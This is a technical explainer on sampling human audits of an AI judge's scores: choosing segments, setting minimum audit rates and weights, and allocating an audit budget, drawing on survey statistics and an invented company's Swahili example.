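Low agreement with a judge may mean that the question has no settled answer. In the empathy study, the weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, almost the same as for the judge. Across the dimensions, agreement between experts had a correlation of 0.67 with the judge's agreement with experts. Experts agreed fairly well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experience (0.29). The comparison slightly favors the judge, because its ratings were compared with the median of three expert ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's rating.

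The riddle study supports the same conclusion. A second native speaker relabelled answers in 19 communities, and kappa between the two speakers ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda. When the two judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the speakers disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. Some apparent judge error is therefore ambiguity in the answer or the riddle.

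If reviewers differ at random around a shared standard, their differences cancel in the average of Y − F, and the company only needs more audits to estimate the judge gap. But if the Swahili reviewer is stricter than the English one, more audits by the same people will not help, because the difference in strictness becomes part of the measured gap.

A study with one annotator per language cannot separate these cases. The Igbo result has this weakness, but deciding whether a model wrote the requested article or refused depends little on taste, and annotators agreed on 97% of an initial sample of 100 responses. The *ATOD* result is more vulnerable because one person decided whether each suggestion was useful, a criterion the paper calls subjective. Having a second person review some of the outputs in each segment, as in the riddle study, would show how much of the disagreement is due to the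 judge.

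## Choosing the segments

Judge errors vary with language, task and length. A company can define segments by any of these because it knows them before it decides which outputs to audit, which is the one strict requirement. Ao and colleagues let the audit probability depend on the customer's case and its metadata, the system that handled it, the judge score and the record of earlier audits, but never on the verified outcome that the audit would reveal. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) sets the same limit for essay marking. Researchers may group essays by anything they have before people mark them, including a language model's score, but not by the human mark.

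The rule follows from the weighting, which counts each audited output 1/π times, so the company has to know π. Suppose staff instead audit every Swahili answer that draws a complaint, and customers complain about 30% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Auditors then see 120 of the 400 wrong answers and 12 of the 600 right ones. The audited mean is 12/132, or 0.09, while the true mean is 0.60. Weights of 1/0.30 and 1/0.02 would correct this, but the company doesn't know those two rates, and to learn them it would have to audit answers that nobody complained about.

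| Fact about an output | When the company learns it | Can it define a segment? |
|---|---|---|
| Task type, language, customer tier, risk tier | With the customer's request | Yes |
| Length, number of tool calls (requests to other software) | When the assistant finishes | Yes |
| Judge score | Before the draw, because the judge scores every output | Yes |
| Verified outcome, or the kind of error an auditor finds | From the audit | No |
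| Complaint | Often days later | Only if it arrives before the draw |

If the company draws its audits at the end of the month, it will already have some complaints, and it can group the answers with complaints into a segment with its own audit probability. Answers without a complaint still need a minimum audit rate. A complaint that arrives after the draw may well justify a review, but the result doesn't belong in the weighted sample because nobody set a probability for that review.

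### Picking variables

Many facts pass the timing rule, but each one a company uses leaves fewer audits for each segment. The best ones give some reason to expect a different judge gap. Mozer and colleagues had ChatGPT score 25,996 school essays that people had already marked, then grouped the essays by ChatGPT's score and by length. Within every score group, people gave short essays lower marks than long ones, by 0.4 points in the lowest group and 1.2 in the highest. Length therefore helped predict the judge's error even when the score was known.

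The judge score is a good candidate for defining segments, because very high scores tend to be inflated. In a second set of 5,294 essays by younger pupils, ChatGPT's scores were too high by about 0.4 points in the lowest score group and by 1.5 to 1.75 points in the highest.

Mozer and colleagues also suggest choosing, before anyone marks an essay, the grouping whose segments differ most in average judge score. This suits their aim of estimating one overall figure more precisely. It would not help the invented company, whose average judge scores range only from 0.88 to 0.92 and are identical for Spanish and Swahili. The company would need other evidence to single out Swahili, such as published results on that language or a small random pilot.

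A segment should also matter to some decision. If the Swahili gap is large, for example, the company can send those customers to human staff. Sometimes the decision alone is reason enough to include a segment. If a contract promises business customers a certain accuracy, the company needs a figure for that tier even if it has no reason to think the judge grades tiers differently.

Finally, a segment needs enough traffic to supply the audits. ChatGPT's error was largest on the short essays with the highest scores, but there were only 34 of them. With an audit probability of 2%, a group that small would get no audits about half the time. A company can audit every output in such a group, combine several months of outputs, or merge the group with a similar one, though merging hides how the two differ.

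### The cost of fine segments

A simulation by Ameur and colleagues shows how many labels a fine division can require. It divided an AI agent's runs into 48 cells, using four lengths, four types of task and three levels of tool use. To estimate the agent's overall success rate, the method corrected the judge's grades in each cell, using labelled runs to learn how often the judge accepted successes and failures there. If a cell had fewer than five labelled successes or fewer than five labelled failures, the method used the judge's error rates across all cells instead.

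| Labelled runs | Share of the agent's runs in cells with enough labels | Mean absolute error of the estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.209 | 0.188 |
| 1,200 | 0.421 | 0.158 |
| 2,400 | 0.643 | 0.119 |
| 4,800 | 0.805 | 0.077 |

An even split of the 4,800 labels would have given each cell 100. A fifth of the agent's runs were still in cells with too few labels, because labels are concentrated in common cells and some cells contain few successes or few failures.

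Ameur and colleagues compared this with a random audit of 12% of the agent's own runs, with weighting. The audit's mean error was 0.018 to 0.020 in every row of the table. It did better because it measures the judge's error directly on the agent under evaluation and needs no separate estimate for each cell. The paper does not report how many runs the 12% came from, so the random audit may not have required less work. It also produced only one overall success rate, so estimating a rate for each of the 48 cells would still require enough audits in each.

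The invented company would face the same problem if it crossed three languages with two risk levels, three lengths and three bands of judge score, making 54 cells. The 1,000 Swahili outputs would be spread over 18 of them, with about 56 in each. A 2% audit rate would give each of those 18 cells roughly one audit a month, even though the average across all 54 would be 37.

### Floors on combinations or on single variables

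The 54 cells come from crossing 11 groups: three languages, two risk levels, three lengths and three score bands. A company can set a floor for each of the 11 groups instead of each of the 54 cells. Survey statisticians have long faced this choice. *A balanced sampling approach for multi-way stratification designs for small area estimation* (Falorsi and Righi, 2008) covers surveys with more cells than sampled units, where no sample can reach every cell. It plans a sample size for the groups of each variable separately. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Multi-Way Survey Stratification And Sampling* (2001), also notes that a sample need not reach every cell.

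An output that belongs to several groups can simply take the highest audit-probability floor among them. Suppose the floors were 10% for Swahili and 5% for high risk. A high-risk Spanish answer would have an audit probability of at least 5%, and a high-risk Swahili answer at least 10%. Every combination of groups gets a positive probability without anyone having to list them all.

Separate floors do not guarantee a useful number of audits in each combination. If 13% of Swahili outputs are high-risk, as in English, there are 130 a month, and a 10% floor yields about 13 audits. Reporting on each variable separately would not reveal a problem in such a combination either. There would be about 13,000 high-risk outputs across all languages, so a gap of −0.60 on the 130 Swahili ones would move the high-risk average by only 0.006.

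A reasonable compromise is to set minimum audit rates for segments defined by a single variable, then add a few combinations where an undetected error would be serious. High-risk Swahili would be a strong candidate. The company's four current segments split traffic by risk only in English, where traffic is plentiful.

### Wrong labels and outputs that fit nowhere

Software often assigns the segment, and it makes mistakes. For example, a language detector might label 300 of the 1,000 Swahili outputs as routine English. Survey statisticians call such misclassified units "stratum jumpers", and Bocci (2006) examined a survey's weights with this problem in mind.

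The weights matter because misfiled outputs are audited at the wrong segment's rate. With a 10% floor, the 700 correctly labelled outputs yield about 70 audits, each counting 10 times. The 300 misfiled outputs are audited at the routine English rate of 1.875%, which yields five or six audits, each counting 53 times. If auditors note the true language, the company can still estimate the gap for all 1,000 outputs, but the estimate is unstable because those five or six audits make up 30% of the weight. If the company relies on the detector's label, it estimates the gap for only the 700. These may be easier to grade, since short or garbled messages are probably hard for both the detector and the judge.

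When auditors find a misfiled output, they should record the corrected label beside the original and leave the recorded probability unchanged. Correcting the label doesn't change the 1.875% chance that the output had of being drawn.

It is also safer to detect the language of the customer's message than that of the agent's reply. The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied in Singapore sometimes replied in the wrong language, once in Vietnamese during an English session. Assigning segments by the language of the reply would put this failure in the Vietnamese segment instead of the English one. The customer's language can still be ambiguous, because some of the coffee brand's customers switch between English and Mandarin within a conversation.

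Some outputs will have no label, perhaps because the detector was unsure or a risk field was empty. If the audit rule lists probabilities only for named segments, these outputs will never be audited. A catch-all segment with its own floor fixes this. The company's four segments cover all 100,000 outputs this month, so its catch-all would be empty, but the first output for a customer who writes in Portuguese would go there.

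The minimum audit rate for a catch-all segment should probably be at least as high as the average audit rate, since outputs that are hard to classify may also be hard for the judge to grade. The segment's average gap between judge and human grades means little, because the segment mixes unrelated outputs. Auditing it is useful mainly because a person reviews unfamiliar outputs and may recognise a group that should have its own segment and minimum rate, including any group that appears after the company has set its rules.

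### Hidden groups inside a segment

Correct labels can still fail to separate groups on which a model performs differently. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups that the labels did not distinguish. These groups tended to be rare, poorly labelled, hard to tell apart from others, or missing a misleading cue that the model relied on.

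*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes a well-known case in which a model that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays did much worse on patients without a chest drain. The drain is a common treatment, so the patients without one were those who most needed a diagnosis. The model was an image classifier, not an AI judge, but averaging over all cases hid its failure and can hide a judge's errors on one segment in the same way.

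Suppose that 2% of the company's routine English answers, or 1,600 a month, are about gift cards, and that the judge gap on them is −0.40. If the gap on the other 98% is −0.002, the gap for the whole segment is −0.01, which matches the company's figures. About 80% of the judge's net error in this segment, the company's largest, would then come from a topic that has no label.

If auditors draw 1,500 routine English outputs at random, they will read about 30 of the gift-card answers. A minimum audit rate that applies to every output therefore covers hidden groups too, and the weighted average counts them in the right proportion. But the company can't control how many outputs are audited from each hidden group. *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020) explains that in household surveys, a group has a fixed sample size if the designers sampled it separately, and usually a random one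 if they did not. The number of gift-card answers audited would usually fall between 19 and 41. A hidden group of 100 outputs would get two audits on average, and none in 15% of months.

Thirty audits may also go unnoticed. They would include about 12 wrong answers that the judge had accepted, scattered among about 200 routine English audits on which the judge and auditor disagree. If someone thought to compare gift cards with everything else, a gap of −0.40 would stand out because its standard error is about 0.1, but a gap of −0.10 would not.

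### Searching the audits for weak groups

Researchers have built tools to make such comparisons automatically. They call the groups slices. According to *CASPER* (2026), one of these tools, Slice Finder, can train a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by recorded properties into groups that do not overlap. It can also search through combinations of properties and test each for statistical significance, and these groups may overlap. Exhaustive searches can return so many groups that researchers have to prune the results.

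Searches of this kind find only groups that the recorded properties can describe. Other methods cluster examples by a neural network's internal representation, which requires no labels. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, so examples that share an unrecorded quirk, such as the way a scanner captured them, may not end up close together.

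Any search that tries many groups will find some that look bad only by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check called JANUS. An auditor lists yes/no properties in advance and splits the examples in two. On the first half, JANUS compares the error rate with and without each property, then shuffles the yes/no labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. JANUS then checks the properties that stood out against the second half, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

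In a test with 160 questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a project's code in a set of linked tables. It got 65% wrong when getting from the project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% wrong when it took one. JANUS confirmed this difference and five others, four of which were variations on it. JANUS confirmed no differences on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. A search tool called SliceLine had reported groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, where it was 51%.

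SliceLine's groups could be real, because JANUS often misses real differences in samples of this size. In simulations, Repantis and colleagues planted a property that raised the error rate by 5 to 15 points, and JANUS confirmed it less than 10% of the time. For JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time, the difference had to be about 36 points in two of the set-ups and 46 in the third. The planted property covered half of the examples, so a rare group like the gift-card answers would be even harder to confirm. JANUS was also no better than a standard significance test with a correction for multiple comparisons, and it gave more false alarms.

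One candidate segment from LongBench v2 shows why the second half of the data is necessary. Questions whose text was dense with names had a measured error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the first half, but only 5 points lower in the second. A company that finds a segment with a high error rate in this month's audits should therefore wait for new audits before reporting how much higher it is.

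It is hard to tell how many weak groups these methods miss in practice. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that earlier work mostly measured whether the examples in a reported group belonged together. Measuring the share of true groups found is harder, because one method may split a group that another merges, and the result depends on what counts as a match. Real data also has no list of hidden groups to check against, so *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compared its discovered groups with ordinary metadata such as age and sex.

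People can help identify segments that the recorded properties miss. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a person says whether selected examples belong to a suspected group. The method selects the examples a classifier is least certain about. In toxic comment detection, a classifier trained on a limited number of these answers identified group members about as accurately as one trained on all the labels.

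Zhang and colleagues looked for problems by reading whole conversations. In one batch, reviewers of the ordering agent raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check confirmed 85. Across all batches, the reviewers established 30 recurring patterns. The judge's instructions had no category for half of these, such as keeping track of the cart or handling an allergy, so no search over the judge's three scores could have shown what they were. Reading is slow, though, and would probably also miss a pattern that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

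Once the company has found a weak group, it has to define that group by something it knows before it draws the audit sample. It could use conversations in which the cart changed, or conversations where the judge noted a suspected bug, since the judge writes its notes before anyone decides what to audit. Both segments would include many conversations with nothing wrong, which the company needs in order to learn how often the judge is right. A phantom item in the cart cannot define a segment, because only an auditor discovers it.

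## Setting the minimum for each segment

The minimum number of audits in each segment depends on what the audits are for. A handful can reveal that the judge fails in a segment. Estimating the size of the judge gap takes dozens, and showing that the judge hardly ever errs takes hundreds.

### What a given number of audits can show

Suppose scores are 0 or 1, and count an error whenever the judge and the auditor disagree. If the judge errs on a share q of a segment's outputs, then

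chance that n random audits include an error = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The hypothetical judge errs on 39% of Swahili answers, so six audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it erred on only 5%, ten audits would have a 40% chance and sixty a 95% chance.

One error is a reason to look further, but it reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap. For that the company averages Y − F over the audits, and the 95% interval around the average extends in each direction by about

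half-width = 1.96 × SD / √n

SD is the standard deviation of Y − F. The company doesn't know it before auditing, but 0.5 is a reasonable guess for planning. With 0-or-1 scores, the SD can exceed 0.5 only if judge and auditor disagree on more than a quarter of outputs, as they do in Swahili, where the SD is 0.55. With an SD of 0.5, ten Swahili audits give a half-width of 0.31. If the estimate equaled the true gap of −0.30, the interval would run from −0.61 to +0.01, and the company could not rule out that the judge is right on average. Sixty audits would give a half-width of 0.13 and an interval from −0.43 to −0.17.

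The half-width formula breaks down when auditors find no errors at all, because the observed SD is then zero and the interval has no width. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide for users of a US health survey, warns about the same kind of interval. It tends to be too narrow for proportions, and the problem is worst when they are close to 0 or 1. A better method is to find the error rate at which n clean audits in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives

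upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3/n

| Random audits in the segment | Chance of seeing an error if 5% of scores are wrong | Half-width for the judge gap (SD 0.5) | Upper bound after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.31 | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.22 | 14% |
| 60 | 95% | 0.13 | 5% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 0.06 | 1% |

The approximation 3/n is slightly too high for small n, so the table uses exact values. These figures apply if the company looks at the results once. If it checks them every week, it needs wider intervals.

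Sixty audits are enough to detect a gap as large as the Swahili one, but not a small one. The Spanish gap is −0.04, and if the SD there is 0.4, reducing the half-width to 0.04 would take about 380 audits.

### Minimums in official statistics

Statistical agencies have the same problem with regions and minority groups, which they call domains. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* defines a small domain as one whose own sample is too small for a satisfactory direct estimate. By that definition, Swahili is a small domain because the company audits so few Swahili answers, and the company can audit more.

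The lowest defensible count is two, because *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem* (2022) points out that estimating the variance within a group from its own sample takes at least two units. Agencies that publish results ask for far more. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of schoolchildren and reports no result for a group with fewer than 62 students. According to NCES's *Minimum School and Student Sample Sizes for Reporting Group Results*, which comes from the statistics centre that runs the assessment, 62 is the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a group differs from the whole population by half a standard deviation. For a test at the usual 5% level, the calculation is

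(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 31

and NAEP doubles it because it does not draw students one by one from the whole population. It chooses areas, then schools within them, then students within those schools, and students at one school resemble each other. The closeness of 62 to the company's 60 is therefore partly a coincidence. Sixty Swahili answers drawn individually at random tell the company more than 62 pupils tell NAEP. Sixty answers from two or three customers' conversations might tell it less. NAEP guards against this too, by requiring that a group's students come from at least five of the areas it sampled.

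The CDC standard for the health survey sets a lower minimum sample size of 30, but it also suppresses a percentage if its 95% interval is 30 or more percentage points wide. With a true Swahili mean of 0.60, thirty audits would meet the minimum but typically fail the width test, since the interval would be about 37 points wide. With sixty audits, the interval would be about 26 points wide and would typically pass.

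These are minimums for publishing a result. If nobody plans the sample to reach them, the groups that most need a figure won't get one. *An Appraisal of Small Area Estimation Methods*, from the American Institutes for Research, reports that NAEP's rule frequently suppresses results for demographic minorities.

Survey designers can avoid this by choosing the precision they want and then calculating the sample size needed to reach it. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) looks for the smallest total sample that meets a precision target in every group and overall, and tests its methods on Statistics Canada's monthly retail survey. *More with Less* (2026) limits the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, to 3% nationally and 8% in each domain.

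An 8% target for the true mean in Swahili allows a standard error of 0.048, which takes about 100 audits. The same target is unsuitable for the judge gap. In routine English the gap is −0.01, so estimating it to within 8% of its value would require auditing nearly three-quarters of the segment's 80,000 outputs. The target for the gap should be an absolute number, such as 0.13.

### How much the judge's scores can save

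The half-width formula treats the judge's scores as given and the SD as a guess. Kim offers a formula that starts from how well the judge predicts human ratings. Let n* be the number of human ratings an evaluator would need with no judge at all, N the number of outputs the judge scores, and σ² the variance of the human ratings. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between a human rating and the best prediction of it from the judge's score. If people review every output with the same probability π, the design is as precise as n* human ratings when

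σ²/n* ≈ (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − ρ²)]

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all N outputs. The second is the penalty for rating only some of them, and it shrinks as the judge gets better. Writing n = πN for the number of human reviews and rearranging gives

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

In Kim's worked case the target is n* = 200 and a pilot study has put ρ² at 0.70. With 2,000 judge scores,

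n = 2,000 × 0.30 / (10 − 0.70) ≈ 65

so 65 human reviews do the work of 200. More judge scores would save little, because n can never fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

Kim warns that a pilot can overestimate ρ², particularly if the pilot is small or unlike the full evaluation. If the true value were 0.50, the same 65 reviews would be equivalent to about 126, and reaching the equivalent of 200 would take 105 reviews. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values.

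For a segment that nobody has audited, the cautious value of ρ² is zero, so the formula gives n = n*. Zero is nearly correct for the invented company's Swahili segment, where ρ² is about 0.01 because the judge accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones. To match 60 human ratings of Swahili answers, the company would need 59.4 reviews, so the judge saves less than one review. If the company used the ρ² from a segment where the judge does well, it would set the Swahili minimum far too low.

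### A rate, a count or both

*Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* lists two basic ways to divide a sample. Proportional allocation samples every group at the same rate, and equal allocation takes the same number from each. As minimums for the invented company they look like this, together with a rule that takes whichever is larger, 0.5% of the segment or 60 audits:

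| Segment | Outputs | 1% everywhere | 60 per segment | Larger of 0.5% and 60 | Floor under the last rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine English | 80,000 | 800 | 60 | 400 | 0.5% |
| High-risk English | 12,000 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 7,000 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0.86% |
| Swahili | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 6% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 580 | |

A uniform 1% rate puts 800 of 1,000 audits in routine English and ten in Swahili. Precision depends far more on the number of audits than on the share of the segment they cover, so a uniform rate gives the least information about the smallest segments. Getting 60 Swahili audits this way would require a 6% rate everywhere, or 6,000 audits, which is three times the company's budget.

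Auditing sixty outputs per segment costs little, but it is a very small sample of routine English. Each audit there would represent 1,333 outputs, and a single disagreement between judge and auditor would shift the estimated gap by 0.017, more than the size of the true gap (−0.01). Routine English alone would add a standard error of about 0.04 to the overall mean. In about 30% of months, auditors would read none of the 1,600 gift-card answers hidden in that segment.

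With 400 audits in routine English, the standard error that segment contributes falls to 0.015, and auditors read about eight gift-card answers a month. The combined rule therefore suits the company. It requires 580 audits, which leaves 1,420 of the 2,000 for other purposes. At the 20 cents and 30 seconds per review that Ao and colleagues assume, the Swahili minimum costs $12 and takes half an hour a month, though finding someone who can read Swahili will probably cost more than the reviews themselves.

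The 0.5% rate and the minimum of 60 audits per segment are choices. A company that can act only on very large gaps could manage with 30 audits, and one with several large hidden groups might want a rate above 0.5%.

### Guaranteed coverage in elections and food aid

California uses a combined rule like this to check its vote-counting machines. According to the California Secretary of State's *What is a 1% Manual Tally?*, officials hand-count the ballots from 1% of precincts, chosen at random. If those precincts miss a race, officials must also count a precinct that includes it. Every race is therefore checked, even a local one held in a few precincts, although a single precinct may have too few ballots to measure a small error.

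The quality control system for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food aid in the United States, is closer to the company's case because it has two levels of review. State agencies check a sample of their households for wrong payments. Federal reviewers then recheck some of those cases, and their findings determine the official error rate. The state review corresponds to the judge score, and the federal review to the audit.

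State and federal reviews both have a minimum number of cases for each state. eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the US government's online code of regulations, requires a state with fewer than 10,000 participating households to review at least 300 cases a year. The minimum rises with the caseload until it reaches 2,400 at 60,000 households. For states that agree not to dispute their error rate on grounds of sample size, it rises only to 1,020. At the standard minimum, a state with 5,000 households reviews about 0.5% of them each month, and a state with a million reviews about 0.02%. eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring* normally requires federal reviewers to recheck at least 150 cases in each of the smallest states (half of a 300-case sample) and 400 in each of the largest (a sixth of a 2,400-case sample).

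The federal agency then corrects each state's figures with an equation in eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance*:

corrected average = y + b(X − x)

Here y is the average wrong payment that federal reviewers found in the rechecked cases, x is the state's average for the same cases, and X is the state's average for its full sample. The slope b measures how closely federal findings follow state findings. If b is 1, the equation becomes X + (y − x), which is the mean judge score plus the judge gap.

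Small states get such heavy coverage because each state is judged on its own error rate. A state whose rate is clearly above the national benchmark two years in a row owes the federal government money, so an accurate national average isn't enough. Skipping reviews also counts against a state. If it completes less than 98% of its required sample, the agency raises its error rates by 2(1 − C) standard errors, where C is the share completed. At 80% completion, the increase is 0.4 standard errors.

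The guarantee applies to states and does not reserve reviews for any county or type of household within a state. It also excludes some households, including those under investigation for deliberate violations. The regulations list these exclusions, so anyone can see which households the error rate does not describe.

### A floor for every output

The SNAP rules require that every household subject to review have an equal or known chance of selection. Similarly, the company's 6% Swahili floor has to apply to each output's chance of being audited, because a 6% average across the segment can hide unaudited outputs, just as the overall 2% did. If the company audited 60 of the 870 routine Swahili answers and none of the 130 high-risk ones, the segment's audit rate would still be 6%.

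Ao and colleagues write the condition as p ≤ π ≤ 1 for every audit decision, where p is the floor. They compare the floor to the capacity that service teams commonly reserve for checking even cases that look easy.

A tiny positive minimum rate meets this condition but can still make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose the company audits 55% of the 100 Swahili answers that the judge rejected and 0.5% of the 900 it accepted. This again comes to about 60 audits. But auditors would see, on average, fewer than two a month of the 344 wrong answers that the judge accepted, and those answers cause nearly all of the gap. Each one they saw would count 200 times and move the estimated gap by 0.20. In about 18% of months they would see none, and the estimate would be around +0.04, as if the judge were slightly too harsh.

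The CDC guide measures this kind of loss with the effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. A standard approximation divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, these 60 audits have an effective sample size of between five and six. With a minimum audit rate of 6% for every output, auditors would see about 21 of the wrongly accepted answers a month, and each would move the estimate by about 0.017. Targeted audits in Swahili should therefore be in addition to the 6%.

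### How the floor enters the interval

In their second proposition, Ao and colleagues work out how much a low floor widens their interval for the judge gap in the worst case. Inverse-probability weighting divides Y − F, which lies between −1 and 1, by an audit probability no lower than the floor p. Each output's contribution therefore lies between −1/p and 1/p, a span of 2/p. They assume nothing else about the contributions, so for a given number of outputs, the interval's width grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, and halving the floor roughly doubles it.

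The result is extremely cautious. With 1,000 Swahili outputs and a floor of 6%, the half-width at 95% confidence is about 3.3, even though the gap must lie between −1 and 1. One reason is that the guarantee holds for any pattern of judge errors and any audit rule that respects the floor, however often the company looks at the results. Auditing more than the floor requires doesn't narrow the interval, because the formula uses only p. In one experiment, Ao and colleagues used such intervals to choose between four systems. The intervals covered the true values in all 1,000 runs, but after 2,000 rounds they were still too wide to identify the best system in any run.

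An ordinary interval uses the spread that auditors observe and is far narrower than the worst-case interval. When every output in a segment has the same audit probability p, the ordinary interval's width grows with 1/√p. Cutting the Swahili floor from 6% to 1.5% would double the ordinary half-width, from 0.13 to 0.25, and multiply the worst-case half-width by about four. The company can reasonably plan with the ordinary interval. The worst-case formula is still useful as a warning against very low floors, because a few heavily weighted audits can make the observed spread misleading, as in the months when auditors see none of the wrongly accepted Swahili answers.

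### Segments too small for the quota

Suppose Portuguese-speaking customers start writing to the company, and the assistant answers 40 of them a month. Auditors can't check 60 answers, so the floor becomes 100% and they read every one. The company then knows the Portuguese gap for that month exactly, but it knows much less about the next month's gap because 40 answers are still a small sample of how the judge handles Portuguese.

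If only the current month matters, a small segment needs fewer than 60 audits. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (2023) gives a formula that turns a precision requirement into a minimum sample. For a segment's average it can be written

n ≥ SD² / (v + SD²/N)

where v is the largest acceptable variance of the estimate and N is the number of outputs in the segment. For a half-width of 0.13 and an SD of 0.5, it gives 57 audits in a very large segment, 54 in one of 1,000 outputs, 37 in one of 100 and 24 in one of 40.

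When reviewers can't manage even that, the company can pool several months of audits. Twenty Portuguese audits a month would add up to 60 in three months. The Center for Assessment's *Guidance for Addressing N-Size in School Accountability and Reporting Systems* describes the same practice for small groups of pupils, with either a simple average over the years or one that gives recent data more weight. But if the judge got worse in the third month, the first two months' results would partly hide the decline.

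The company could also merge Portuguese with Spanish, as the CDC guide suggests for neighbouring age groups, but it is better to merge only the reported figures and keep a separate, higher floor for Portuguese. If the merged segment of 7,040 outputs got 60 random audits, auditors would read a Portuguese answer about once every three months.

### Higher floors where errors cost more

The Center for Assessment guidance allows lower minimums where the consequences are smaller, and it allows one school system to use different minimums for different decisions. By the same reasoning, a segment where a missed error could do serious harm should have more than 60 audits.

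High-risk English is the obvious candidate. Suppose the company wants evidence that the judge approves dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of these outputs. Sixty audits without a case would show only that the rate is probably below 5%. Supporting the 1% claim would take 300 audits without a case, which would raise the segment's minimum audit rate from 0.5% to 2.5% and the total minimum from 580 audits to 820. If the company found one case in n audits, the upper bound would rise from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and it would need about 470 audits to support the same claim. The company in the example keeps its 580-audit minimum and can take any extra audits like these from the remaining 1,420.

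## Spending the rest of the audit budget

The company's minimums take up 580 of its 2,000 monthly audits, leaving 1,420 to allocate. The best allocation depends on what the company wants to learn. If it wants the most precise estimate of the overall mean, it can use the method that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934.

### Neyman allocation

Write W for a segment's share of all outputs, n for the number of random audits in it, and σ for its spread, meaning the standard deviation of Y − F. The company knows the mean judge score exactly, so its uncertainty about the overall mean comes only from the estimated gaps:

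variance of the estimated overall mean = sum over segments of W²σ²/n

One more audit in a segment lowers that segment's term by about W²σ²/n². As long as this saving is larger in one segment than in another, moving an audit to the first lowers the total. The moves stop paying when Wσ/n is the same everywhere, which gives Neyman's rule:

audits in a segment ∝ outputs in the segment × σ

Dividing this by the number of outputs gives the audit probability, π = λσ, where λ is the constant that makes the audits add up to the budget.

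To apply the rule, the company needs σ, the spread of Y − F, for each segment. For simplicity, suppose the judge gives every output in a segment the same score, such as 0.92 for each routine English answer, and auditors score answers 0 or 1. Then only Y varies, so σ = √(θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the segment's true mean. For Swahili, σ = √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49.

| Segment | Spread (σ) | Even 2% | Neyman | Neyman with the floor | Neyman if the Swahili spread is wrongly taken as 0.05 |
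|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine English | 0.29 | 1,600 | 1,516 | 1,494 | 1,538 |
| High-risk English | 0.37 | 240 | 291 | 287 | 296 |
| Spanish | 0.35 | 140 | 161 | 159 | 163 |
| Swahili | 0.49 | 20 | 32 | 60 | 3 |
| Standard error of the overall mean | | 0.00680 | 0.00676 | 0.00678 | 0.00717 |

(These standard errors are smaller than the earlier figure of 0.009, which assumed a judge that scores 0 or 1.)

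Neyman's rule raises the number of Swahili audits from 20 to 32 because the auditors' verdicts vary most there. The increase is no larger because Swahili makes up only 1% of the outputs.

The improvement over an even 2% is about 0.7% of the standard error. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reduction in variance is proportional to how much σ varies from output to output, as long as no probability hits a limit. The improvement is small here because σ varies little in the invented company, where four outputs in five have the same σ and the rest are close to it. Neyman's rule is more useful when the judge is almost always right on a large part of the outputs and erratic on the rest.

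### The version with a floor

Adding the floor, p, changes the rule to

π = min(1, max(p, λσ))

Each output's audit probability is λσ or its segment's floor, whichever is higher, up to a maximum of 1. For the company, λ starts at 0.066, which would give Swahili outputs a probability of 3.2%. The Swahili floor is 6%, so Swahili gets 60 audits and the other three segments share 1,940, which lowers λ slightly. All three stay above their floors, so the calculation ends. If one had dropped below, the company would have fixed it at its floor too and repeated the step.

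Raising Swahili from 32 audits to 60 increases the standard error of the overall mean by about 0.3%, but it shrinks the 95% half-width for the Swahili gap from 0.17 to 0.12.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for a given floor and average audit rate, no other rule achieves a lower variance, even if it adjusts itself as audits come in. Ao and colleagues offer a similar rule as an option in their method. The proof takes the floor as given and concerns the variance of one overall figure, so it doesn't help in deciding how high the floor for Swahili should be.

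### When the judge supplies the spread

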